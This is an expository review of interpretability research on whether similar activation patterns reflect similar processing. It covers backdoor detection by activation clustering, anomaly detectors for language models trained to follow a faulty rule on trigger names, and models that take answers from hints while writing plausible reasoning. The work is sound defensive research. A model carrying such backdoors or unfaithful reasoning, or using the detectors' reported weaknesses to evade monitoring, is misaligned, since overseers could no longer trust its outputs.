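Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, created a known difference in processing through training. They gave networks a "backdoor", a weakness that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer when its input contains a certain mark, called a trigger. To do this, they added the mark to examples of one class, labeled them as another class, and mixed them into the training data. In MNIST, the mark was a pattern of inverted pixels in a corner, and marked 9s were labeled 0. In a set of traffic signs, they added a picture of a sticky note to stop signs and labeled them "speed limit". In a set of film reviews, they added a signature to positive reviews and labeled them "negative".

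The trained network outputs "0" for both an ordinary 0 and a marked 9. Chen and colleagues reasoned that it recognises the ordinary 0 by features of a 0, and the marked 9 by the mark together with features of a 9. They expected this difference to show up in the activations.

To test this, they ran the training examples through the network and recorded the activation profiles in the last hidden layer. For each label separately, they reduced each profile to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, a method for finding directions that vary independently, and then split the examples into two groups with k-means. Reducing the profiles to 6 or 14 numbers worked about as well.

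The table gives the accuracy of the split and its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that were planted with the share of planted examples that were flagged. Accuracy alone would be misleading because, if 10% of examples are planted, labeling every example ordinary gives 90% accuracy but an F1 score of 0.

| Data | Share planted | Clustered by | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
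| MNIST digits | 10% | Activations | 99.97% | 99.96% |
| MNIST digits | 10% | Raw pixels | 58.6% | 15.8% |
| MNIST digits | 33% | Raw pixels | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Traffic signs | 15% or 33% | Activations | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 10% | Activations | 100% | 100% |

Clustering the raw pixels provides the control that was missing for the tilted 1s. When 10% of the images were planted, clustering the pixels did worse than labeling every image ordinary, so the network contributed a lot to the near-perfect split of the activations. When 33% were planted, clustering the pixels did much better, although clustering the activations was still nearly perfect.

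K-means might instead have split a varied class along some natural division. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and planted marked 4s, 5s and 6s in it. K-means still separated the planted images from the ordinary ones with 99.9% accuracy. They suggest that this is because the network had to distinguish 7s, 8s and 9s from 4s, 5s and 6s but not from each other. The profiles of the marked images were close to those of unmarked 4s, 5s and 6s.

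This explanation also makes the result harder to interpret. The planted images show different digits from the ordinary ones and also carry a mark. The layer may have separated the two sets mainly because it still represented a marked 9 as something like a 9. The separation is good evidence that the layer represents the two sets differently, but it doesn't show which neurons produced the answer "0" in each case.

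Since k-means always splits a class in two, Chen and colleagues also needed a way to tell whether a split was meaningful. The silhouette score was unreliable, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for classes with planted examples and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. For warning signs it was 0.09 with or without planted examples, even though k-means had separated the planted signs perfectly. The gap statistic also mostly failed.

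The best method was to remove one group, train a new network without it, and see how that network classified the removed examples. When the group was ordinary, the new network gave 57% to 100% of the examples their original label. When the group was planted, it did so for at most 5%. For instance, it classified 90% of the marked 9s as 9s. I find this more convincing than the clusters alone because it shows that the planted examples got their label for a different reason, namely that the original network had to learn it from those examples. However, this method tests what the network learned from its data and doesn't identify the components involved.

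These results come from a few datasets, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering does not separate every planted difference.

### Clustering relevance maps to find a source tag

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) looked for image classifiers that get the right answer from a similarly irrelevant cue. They already knew of one from manual inspection. It was a Fisher vector model, an older design that is not a deep neural network, and it relied on a source tag, a small copyright notice near the bottom of the picture, to recognise horses. The tag appears in about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of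 9,963 photographs.

The researchers then tested whether clustering would find the same thing. They clustered attributions rather than activations, using relevance maps that score each pixel for its contribution to the output. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) note in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that relevance scores, unlike activations, are directly linked to the prediction.

Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the output and works backwards, dividing the relevance of each unit among the units that feed into it:

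Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

They shrank each map to a 20-by-20 grid, linked it to its nearest neighbours, and used spectral clustering to look for groups with few links between them. This method computes numbers called eigenvalues from the links. If the maps fall into four unconnected groups, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. If a few links connect the groups, four eigenvalues are small and the next is clearly larger. The position of this jump suggests how many groups to look for.

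For "horse", the method found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the remaining two, it relied on the source tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. The tag probably formed two groups because it covers different parts of the map in the two formats. If so, the number of groups overstates the number of strategies, since a classifier could look for the tag in the same way wherever it appears.

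Clustering the photographs themselves gave only one main group. So did clustering the relevance maps of a deep network that recognised horses about equally well (81.6% average precision, compared with 80.5% for the Fisher vector model). The four groups therefore reflected how the Fisher vector model used the photographs, not just what the photographs looked like.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited images to test the role of the tag. When they removed it from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a car, the model's answer changed to "horse". Removing the tag had almost no effect on the deep network. These edits show that the tag caused the Fisher vector model's answers, which clustering alone could not show. Like the baseball patches, they don't show which internal components were responsible.

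The deep network had a different weakness, which manual inspection had missed. The researchers had made its images square by repeating the border pixels, which in aeroplane pictures were mostly plain blue sky. One group of relevance maps showed that the network was using this padding to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which supports this interpretation of the group. This result is more impressive than finding the source tag again, because the researchers did not know what to look for.

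Pahde and colleagues apply related methods to medical data, including images of skin lesions and chest X-rays, with both planted artefacts and ones that were already there. Some of these methods detect unusual attributions in hidden layers, and others detect unusual activations. People with medical knowledge then have to judge whether an unusual group reflects a shortcut, because it might equally consist of patients with a rare condition.

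### Detecting unusual processing behind familiar answers

Chen and colleagues had both kinds of example in the data they clustered. A harder task, called mechanistic anomaly detection, is to record a model's activations on trusted inputs and then notice when the model handles a new input in an unusual way. Researchers hope to detect an unusual mechanism without first having to understand it.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions in two ways. Each model was supposed to answer correctly if the prompt contained a name from one list, like Alice, and to use a faulty rule if it contained a name from another list, like Bob. In a made-up example, Bob might check only the first digit of the total. Alice and Bob would then both accept 23 + 45 = 68, but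 only Bob would accept 23 + 45 = 61. The model's answer to the first sum therefore wouldn't show which method it used.

The researchers trained the detectors to model normal activations using easy Alice questions, then tested them on hard questions with new names. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation profile is from the average trusted profile, allowing for the usual variation and correlation between neurons. Another compared how crowded the space is around a profile with how crowded it is around that profile's neighbours.

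They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random Bob question a higher anomaly score than a random Alice question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table shows the average AUROC across the detectors for four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
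| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic, and the best reached 1.00 on addition in both models. On several other tasks they were close to guessing. Llama never learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob on three of the tasks, which explains some of the detectors' poor results on that model. But it did learn to do so for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still failed on those tasks.

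When the detectors worked, they did not depend on the answer being strange. The detector based on crowding had an AUROC of 0.84 for Mistral when Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.81 when they would disagree. For Llama, the AUROC was about 0.76 or 0.77 in both cases.

However, the detectors might have responded to the names rather than the method. In an earlier version with only "Alice" and "Bob", activations could reveal which name was in the prompt. Johnston and colleagues added more names to make this harder, and performance fell on most tasks. To choose a rule, the model still has to represent which kind of name it has seen. A detector could pick up on this whether or not the model then followed different steps. The high scores therefore support a claim about what the model represents, and a weaker claim about the steps it follows.

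Johnston and colleagues also built detectors from attribution scores, which estimated how ablating each attention head would change the model's preference between "Yes" and "No". These detectors were worse overall than the activation-based ones, but they sometimes did modestly better than guessing where activations gave no signal. Across models, tasks and layers, the results of the two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97, compared with only 0.60 between an activation-based and an attribution-based detector. Attribution scores thus seem to contain some different information, although simply combining them with activations did not improve performance.

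Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, vary a model's weights instead of using activations. Much as Gordon and colleagues did for susceptibilities, they sample many slightly altered versions of the weights and check whether the model's loss on a new input rises and falls with its loss on trusted inputs. A low correlation suggests that the new input depends on different weights. In language models, the method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for several types of planted trigger. It is closer to testing a causal claim than activation distance is, because it measures what happens when the weights change, but it doesn't identify the components responsible.

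### Differences that nobody planted

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, looked for unusual processing in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they had not trained to behave unusually. They wrote 155 sets of four physics problems. The problems in each set differed only in a detail that a computer algebra system had proved irrelevant to the answer. In one set, the model had to find an object's kinetic energy, and the floor area of the laboratory varied from 10 to 80 square metres. The model answered 36 joules each time, but the probability it assigned to this answer fell by a factor of 2.8 between the smallest floor and the largest.

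In half of the 140 sets in the main analysis, the model's confidence depended noticeably on the irrelevant detail. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to identify these sets before the model answered. Its AUROC was 0.76 at the best layer. A classifier that used only the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.73, and the difference was too small to show that the probe was better.

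The probe learned from labelled examples, so it doesn't show that the sensitive sets would form a cluster. Disabling four attention heads almost completely removed the drop in confidence on 20 strongly affected sets, while random changes of the same size had little effect. This is good evidence that those heads were involved. Mishra and colleagues note that it doesn't settle whether the model used the irrelevant detail as a step in its reasoning.

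Output probabilities may be a better place than activations to look for a shortcut. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that take an answer from a hint while writing out plausible reasoning. To identify such cases, they removed the hint and checked whether the model still got the answer right. Using only output probabilities, they found that models that took a shortcut tended to settle on an answer early in their reasoning.

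Their results also allow a rough comparison between planted shortcuts and less artificial ones. In some tests, they had trained the model to exploit hidden hints. In others, they told an ordinary model that "a Stanford professor" thought a particular answer was correct. The trained shortcuts were easier to detect for both models and both kinds of task. For a 3-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems, for example, the AUROC was 0.87 for hidden hints and 0.78 for the professor hints. The two kinds of hint differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive, but it is a reason to expect lower success rates outside planted cases.

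More direct evidence about the clustering method of Chen and colleagues comes from backdoors that networks can have without anyone planting them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that silhouette scores from activation clustering did not distinguish sets of images containing examples of these backdoors from clean sets.

Researchers mostly rely on planted differences because, as Keenan and colleagues point out, they cannot reliably obtain models that reason abnormally in natural settings. Success on a planted difference shows that a method can detect at least one real difference in what a network relies on. A method that failed this test would be hard to trust elsewhere. But training may make a planted difference unusually clear, and the researcher already knows that it exists. An ordinary class may contain no such difference, or many with no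 clear boundaries between them.

Matching a known difference also doesn't establish that the network processes the members of each group alike. When Chen and colleagues merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class, k-means correctly put nearly all the ordinary images in one group. That group still contained three different digits, and nobody tested whether the network recognised them in the same way.

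## How strongly does a shared pattern support a shared process?

Researchers rarely know how a network processes an input, so they usually reason backwards from its activations. They argue that inputs that go through a certain process produce a certain pattern, so other inputs that produce this pattern must have gone through the same process. "Process" can mean the components that produce the output (the causal claim) or the steps those components carry out (the procedural claim). Under either meaning, the conclusion can be false even if the premises are true. Neuroscientists reason the same way from brain scans, and one has estimated how strong this evidence is in a well-known case.

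### Reverse inference in brain imaging

An imaging experiment normally shows that a brain region becomes active when people carry out some mental process. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, discusses "reverse inference", which means inferring the process from the active region. For example, one study found more activity in the striatum of rats when they nursed pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers took striatal activity as a sign of reward and concluded that nursing was more rewarding than cocaine.

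Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Rain makes a street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone might have washed it. The inference about the rats would be valid only if the striatum were active when an animal experienced reward and at no other time.

Poldrack treats reverse inference as evidence that can be weak or strong. He estimated how strongly activity in Broca's area supports an inference to language processing. To do this, he counted how often a 20-millimetre cube in this area was active in BrainMap, a database with 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers.

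| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 19.1% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others, so activity was about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it, a ratio called the Bayes factor. If a researcher starts out 50% confident that a task involves language, seeing the region active should raise this to 69%. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong. Activity in this region is therefore only weak evidence of language processing, even though the region is known for its role in language.

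The conclusion also depends on how probable language was to begin with. Only 27% of the comparisons in the database involved language. For a comparison picked at random from those in which the region was active, the probability of language is 166/365, or 45%. Inactivity is even less informative, because the region was inactive in 81% of the language comparisons. Finding it inactive would lower a starting probability of 50% only to 47%.

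Smaller regions gave stronger evidence, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre one. Neurons in a network can also differ in how much evidence they provide. In the earlier example of Chang and colleagues' method, the ratio is 10 for neuron Q but only 1.05 for neuron P. A researcher who selects neurons for their high ratios should measure the ratios again on new inputs, because some will have been high by chance.

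### Bayes' rule for a pair of inputs

The same calculation works for two inputs with similar activation profiles or binary patterns. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and Bayes' rule is

odds of a shared process after seeing alike patterns = odds before × P(alike patterns | same process) / P(alike patterns | different processes)

The last probability is the false-match rate. To illustrate the rule with made-up numbers, suppose 300 of 1,000 pairs of inputs share a process. Patterns are alike in 90% of these pairs, which gives 270 true matches, and in 30% of the other 700, which gives 210 false matches. A pair whose patterns are alike therefore has a 270/480, or about 56%, chance of sharing a process. The table shows how this chance changes with the two rates.

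| Comparison | Alike if the process is the same | Alike if the processes differ | Chance of a shared process if alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| No missed matches | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Better controlled | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Better controlled, more missed matches | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The false-match rate matters most. Cutting it from 30% to 5% raises the chance of a shared process from 56% to 89%, while catching every true match barely helps. A comparison with a 5% false-match rate is much more convincing than the original even if it misses half of the true matches.

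Similar patterns in a second layer may add little evidence of a shared process. If the second match were independent of the first and had the same rates, the chance of a shared process would rise from 56% to 79%. But if whatever made the first layer's patterns similar also guarantees a match in the second layer, the chance stays at 56%.

To measure these rates, a researcher needs pairs of inputs whose processing is already known, and planted differences provide some of them. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, k-means almost never grouped a marked 9 with an ordinary 0, so the false-match rate was close to zero. The rate could be much higher for differences that nobody planted.

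### Similar inputs give similar activations in almost any network

Similar inputs are the main source of false matches. If two photographs differ only slightly in each pixel, a neuron's weighted sums for them will also differ only slightly, unless its weights are large. A ReLU can't increase the difference. This holds whether the weights are trained or random.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* how misleading a shared pattern can be when researchers compare two networks. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two tables, one for each network, that list how similar every pair of inputs is in some layer. The score goes up to 1, and a high score means that the same pairs of inputs are similar in both networks.

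The researchers made two random networks by adding large amounts of noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. They also compared the trained network with a copy trained further on CIFAR-10. On 20 images, the first layers of the random networks had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the two trained networks. The random networks had learned nothing in common, but both preserved the similarities between the images.

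To correct for this, Cui and colleagues subtract the part of each table that the inputs can explain:

corrected similarity = similarity in the layer − α × similarity of the inputs

They choose α by least squares, so that the corrected values are as small as possible overall. The table below uses made-up similarities for three pairs of images, for which α is 1.

| Pair | Similarity of the inputs | Similarity in the layer | Corrected similarity |
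|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Pair 1 is the most similar in the layer, but only because its images were already similar. The network itself has made pair 3 more alike. After correcting for input similarity, CKA fell to 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained networks, and one would expect the trained networks to score higher.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether the measures could distinguish trained networks from random ones. They compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how often the similarity was clearly higher than between random networks. Averaged over eight blocks of layers, it was clearly higher 24% of the time with ordinary CKA and 50% with the corrected version. When they instead made the random networks by shuffling the trained weights, the figures were 41% and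 51%, so the benefit of the correction depends on how the random networks are made.

The correction worked mainly in early layers. In the last four blocks, neither version could reliably identify the trained pairs. Cui and colleagues suggest that the late layers really differ because the two datasets contain different classes. They also acknowledge that a simple subtraction may not remove all of the inputs' influence in deep layers. Since the method compares raw pixels, it can also miss similarities that are obvious to people, such as the similarity between two photographs of the same dog taken from different sides.

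A researcher could apply the same subtraction to pairs of inputs within one network before clustering them. But a low corrected similarity would not show that the network processes a pair differently. Two nearly identical photographs of a dog, for example, probably go through the same process. The prior probability of a shared process is already high, and their similar activations add little to it.

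### When equivalent networks give different similarities

Patterns can also differ when the function is the same. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) demonstrates this with a network whose inputs are directions on a circle. The network has four ReLU neurons whose preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. A neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

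Suppose the neurons prefer directions of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. An input at 0 degrees gives the profile (1, 0, 0, 0) and an input at 90 degrees gives (0, 1, 0, 0), so the cosine similarity of the two profiles is 0. If all four preferred directions turn by 45 degrees, the profiles become (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.5. The network can still reproduce every input exactly if its output weights turn by the same amount.

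No direction on the circle is special, so the starting angle of the neurons is arbitrary. But a researcher who grouped inputs with a cosine above 0.4 would put these two inputs in the same group in one network and in different groups in the other. If some directions were special in the task, the starting angle could also matter to the function.

The effect shrinks when more neurons cover the circle. For n neurons of this kind, where n is a multiple of four, the largest change in similarity is (2/n) × tan(π/n). This is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But training can undo this benefit. In some of the experiments, it aligned 15 neurons along only four directions, and a penalty on high activations left only four neurons active.

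Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce rotated versions of a handwritten Japanese character. They estimated each network's starting angle and studied the networks with 15 active neurons. The size of this angle correlated at 0.76 with how similarly a network represented two images 25 degrees apart, but at 0.03 with its error in reproducing the images. The more two networks' angles differed, the lower their CKA (correlation −0.91). So the networks did the task about equally well, but differed systematically in which images they represented as similar.

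This makes different patterns weak evidence of different processes. The correction by Cui and colleagues can't generally remove the effect, because it adjusts for similarities between inputs, and every network here gets the same inputs. But the study compares different networks, so it doesn't show how often two inputs to the same network would have different patterns despite sharing a process.

### Controls and what they rule out

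Each of the following controls deals with a different way in which similar inputs could produce a group.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run the inputs through an untrained network | The architecture and the inputs are enough to produce the group | Training may only have sharpened a similarity that was already in the inputs |
| Cluster the raw inputs | The group is already obvious in the pixels or words | The inputs may be alike in a way that the chosen measure misses |
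| Compare inputs that match in wording or appearance but need different operations | Surface similarity is enough to put an input in the group | The inputs may differ in something else, such as topic or position |
| Compare inputs that look different but need the same operation | The group depends on surface similarity | The network may represent the operation without using it to produce the output |

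Srivastava and colleagues applied the first control and found no visible clusters in an untrained network's last hidden layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of comparisons, so a standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the photographs.

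The test repeats the whole analysis on B networks with random weights. The p-value is

(1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. For groups of activations, the score could measure how well the clusters match a category the researcher cares about.

The study applied this test to probes, which learn from labelled examples, rather than to clusters. It used BERT, an older language model, and film reviews labelled positive or negative. Probes identified the sentiment better than chance from every layer of the trained model, but no layer gave significantly better results than the same layer in 100 randomly reinitialised copies. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers gave significantly better results than the copies.

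These results show that an untrained network preserves enough of the words for a probe to detect sentiment nearly as well as it can from the trained model. The trained model may still contain information about sentiment. In another experiment, the researchers kept the learned word vectors of the language model Pythia-160m but randomised its later layers. A probe on the last layer still explained 38% of the variation in the locations of named places, compared with about 45% for a probe on the word vectors. Probes on the fully trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random ones. This version of the control is useful for language models because it separates what the word vectors contain from what later layers add.

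*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the second control. The researchers used attribution scores to measure how much different tasks relied on the same neurons, and found that the tasks fell into four cognitive domains. They then replaced neuron overlap with three measures of similarity between the prompts: word frequencies, sentence embeddings from a separate model, and the language model's own input vectors. None recovered the four domains as well as neuron overlap did, which makes it less likely that the domains only reflect similar prompts. Sentence embeddings are a stricter control than word frequencies because they can also capture similar meanings in different words.

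### Do groups of reasoning steps only reflect shared words?

Shared words can cause activations to form groups. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, then ran k-means on activations from Chinchilla, a large language model. The two resulting groups closely matched the added words, but matched the sentiment of the reviews no better than chance.

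The activations still contained information about the sentiment, but the added word was more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) reduced this problem by clustering the activations and then normalising each cluster separately. Afterwards, the main direction of variation matched the correct labels instead of the added words. A group can therefore reflect an irrelevant word even if the same activations also contain the information the researcher was looking for.

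The same thing could happen with groups of reasoning steps, such as the categories that Venhoff and colleagues found in models' written reasoning. Suppose one group contains sentences that check a result, and many of them begin with "Wait". They might be grouped together because they all check something, or only because they share that word. The table gives made-up cosine similarities between "Wait, is 6 × 7 really 42?" and four other sentences.

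| Sentence | Contains "wait" | Checks a result | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, did I carry the 1?" | Yes | Yes | 0.7 |
| "They wait 20 minutes for a bus." | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| "Substituting x = 3 gives 12, as required." | No | Yes | 0.4 |
| "Let y be the width." | No | No | 0.3 |

In this example, sharing the word adds 0.3 to the similarity and sharing the operation adds only 0.1. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) uses a ratio for comparing the effects of a word's form and its meaning, which also works here:

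(similarity with only the word shared − similarity with only the operation shared) / (highest similarity − lowest similarity)

This gives (0.6 − 0.4)/(0.7 − 0.3) = 0.5. A positive value means the word contributes more than the operation, and a value of 1 means the word accounts for everything. A real study would average over many sentences. The researchers also compute the ratio from the word vectors before any layer has processed them, to find out how much of the effect was already there.

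The four controls would test the "checking" group in different ways:

- **Untrained network:** Keep the learned word vectors and randomise the later layers. If the group still appears, the later layers did not need to learn anything about checking to produce it.
- **Raw inputs:** Cluster the sentences by word frequency. If this gives nearly the same group, the activations add little evidence.
- **Matched wording:** Compare only sentences that contain "wait". If the bus sentence is as close to the checks as they are to each other, the group probably reflects the word.
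- **Different wording, same operation:** See whether the sentence about substituting x = 3 joins the group. If it does, and other sentences without "wait" stay out, the word can't be the only explanation.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports several tests of this kind on three language models. The researchers trained probes to identify reasoning operations from the models' activations, and compared them with classifiers that saw only the text. The probes' AUROC was higher by 0.041 to 0.097, so the text carried a lot of the information, but not all of it. The researchers also compared passages with similar wording, and passages that contained words typical of a different operation. Those words usually did not make the probe choose the wrong operation.

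This is good evidence that the models represent more than the wording of a passage. However, the probes' success doesn't show that unsupervised clustering would find the same operations. Position was also informative. In Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier given only a passage's position had an AUROC of 0.708. Checks might, for example, come mostly near the end of a solution, so a matched comparison should control for position as well as wording.

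A researcher can also estimate the false-match rate from a set of matched pairs. Suppose they collect 200 pairs of sentences that match in wording and position, where the model checks a result in one sentence but not in the other. If the activations are alike in 10 of these pairs, the estimated rate is 10/200, or 0.05. The estimate depends on the labels correctly describing what the model did as well as what it wrote, because a model can write "let me check" without checking anything.

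## Can patterns and computation come apart?

Controls can reduce false matches, but a network's activation patterns still don't have to reflect what it computes. Someone can change a network's weights so that two inputs with unrelated activation profiles get nearly identical ones, while every output stays the same. Training usually produces more orderly patterns than this, but trained networks still represent some of what they compute much more strongly than the rest, use single neurons for several purposes, and carry information that barely affects the output.

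These effects can cause false groupings, where inputs have similar patterns but the network processes them differently, and missed groupings, where the network processes inputs alike but their patterns differ.

### Changing the patterns without changing the outputs

The simplest case is a linear network, which has no activation function. With one hidden layer and no biases, it computes

f(x) = W₂W₁x

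and W₁x is the hidden activation profile. Take any matrix A that has an inverse, replace W₁ with AW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The new network computes W₂A⁻¹AW₁x. A⁻¹ and A cancel out, so the output is the same as before for every input, but the hidden profile is now AW₁x.

For example, suppose W₁ leaves the input unchanged and the output is 3h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden activations. The input (1, 0) has the profile (1, 0) and the output 3. The input (0, 1) has the profile (0, 1) and the output −2. The two profiles have a cosine similarity of 0. Now let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1), so that its inverse has the rows (1, −10) and (0, 10). The profiles become (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), with a cosine similarity of 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. The output formula becomes 3h₁ − 50h₂, which still gives 3 for the first input and 3 − 5 = −2 for the second.

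A researcher who grouped inputs by cosine would separate these two in the original network and group them in the new one. Depending on the choice of A, the cosine of their profiles can take any value between −1 and 1, so the construction can produce both false and missed groupings.

However, the construction changes which neurons produce the output. In the original network, only h₁ contributes to the output for (1, 0) and only h₂ contributes for (0, 1). In the new one, h₁ contributes 3 for both inputs, and h₂ subtracts 5 for (0, 1). The similar profiles correctly reflect that both inputs rely on h₁. But a difference of only 0.1 in h₂ reverses the sign of the output, so the similarity doesn't show that the network does almost the same thing with both inputs.

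### When does similarity track function?

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every set of weights that minimises the training error of a linear network with one hidden layer. They describe four overlapping types of solution, which differ in what else the weights minimise. "Size" in the table means the sum of the squared entries.

| Type of solution | What else the weights minimise | Similarities between inputs |
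|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The size of the overall mapping W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | The size of the hidden activations and output weights | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | The size of all the weights | Fixed by the training data |

Braun and colleagues illustrated the freedom of the first two types with a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly but make the items' hidden profiles, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. In a minimum representation-norm solution, by contrast, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar profiles. In a minimum weight-norm solution, the similarities between profiles reflect both the hierarchy and how similar the inputs are.

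This largely answers the worry raised by the matrix A. Similarity between profiles reflects function if something forces the network into one of the last two types. Comparing two networks also requires both to be of the same type, because the two types generally determine different similarities for the same function.

Matrix A moved the example network far from both types. The table compares the transformed network with the original and with a third network that has the same outputs but the smallest possible hidden activations and output weights.

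| Network | Profile of (1, 0) | Profile of (0, 1) | Output weights | Cosine | Size of activations and output weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, −2) | 0 | 15 |
| Changed by A | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | (3, −50) | 0.995 | 2,511 |
| Smallest | (1.58, 0) | (−1.05, 0) | (1.90, 0) | −1 | 7.2 |

In the smallest network, the two profiles point in opposite directions, which matches the outputs of 3 and −2. The network changed by A is also more fragile, since an error of 0.01 in h₂ changes its output by 0.5, compared with 0.02 in the original network. Braun and colleagues prove that random noise in the weights does the least harm in minimum representation-norm solutions, so if a network had to withstand such noise, its activation similarities would be more likely to reflect its function.

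Accuracy on new data and robustness to noisy inputs are each compatible with almost arbitrary similarities between activation patterns. A researcher therefore can't take either as a sign that a network's groups are meaningful.

Braun and colleagues found a similar result in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons. They trained it on MNIST from small starting weights, which led images of the same digit to produce similar hidden activations. They then altered the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image.

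They also used changes that leave a ReLU network's outputs exactly the same. One multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. This rescaling can change cosines but not binary patterns. Dividing each neuron's activations by their maximum, as Bäuerle and colleagues do, would undo it. Another adds neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero. Dividing by the maximum would make these neurons distort the groups more, because it gives them as much influence as any others.

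### Does training choose orderly patterns?

Braun and colleagues describe which solutions exist but don't show which ones training finds. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies a deep linear network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few examples at a time. Ziyin and Chuang model the effect of the method's random, finite steps as an extra penalty on large gradients. Replacing W₁ and W₂ as above leaves the error unchanged but changes the gradients, so the penalty favours some versions of the network over others.

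They prove that two such networks end up with the same similarities between inputs in every layer, apart from overall scale, even if the networks have different depths and receive different linear transformations of the inputs. Almost all other solutions with the same error lack this property, so training can restrict the solution far more than the error alone does.

The proof assumes linear layers and random label errors that are independent of the inputs. According to *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), networks no longer agree in this way if training includes weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. This fits the results of Braun and colleagues, since their minimum weight-norm solutions have fixed similarities for a given set of inputs, but those similarities depend on the form of the inputs.

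Scarce or noisy data can also prevent agreement between networks. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) derives the correlation between what two linear networks learn from separate noisy datasets. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the correlation is 0.91 when there are eleven times as many examples as numbers in each input, 0.5 when there are twice as many, and 0 when the two are equal. Agreement dipped in the same way in nonlinear networks, and closer agreement did not always mean lower error on new data.

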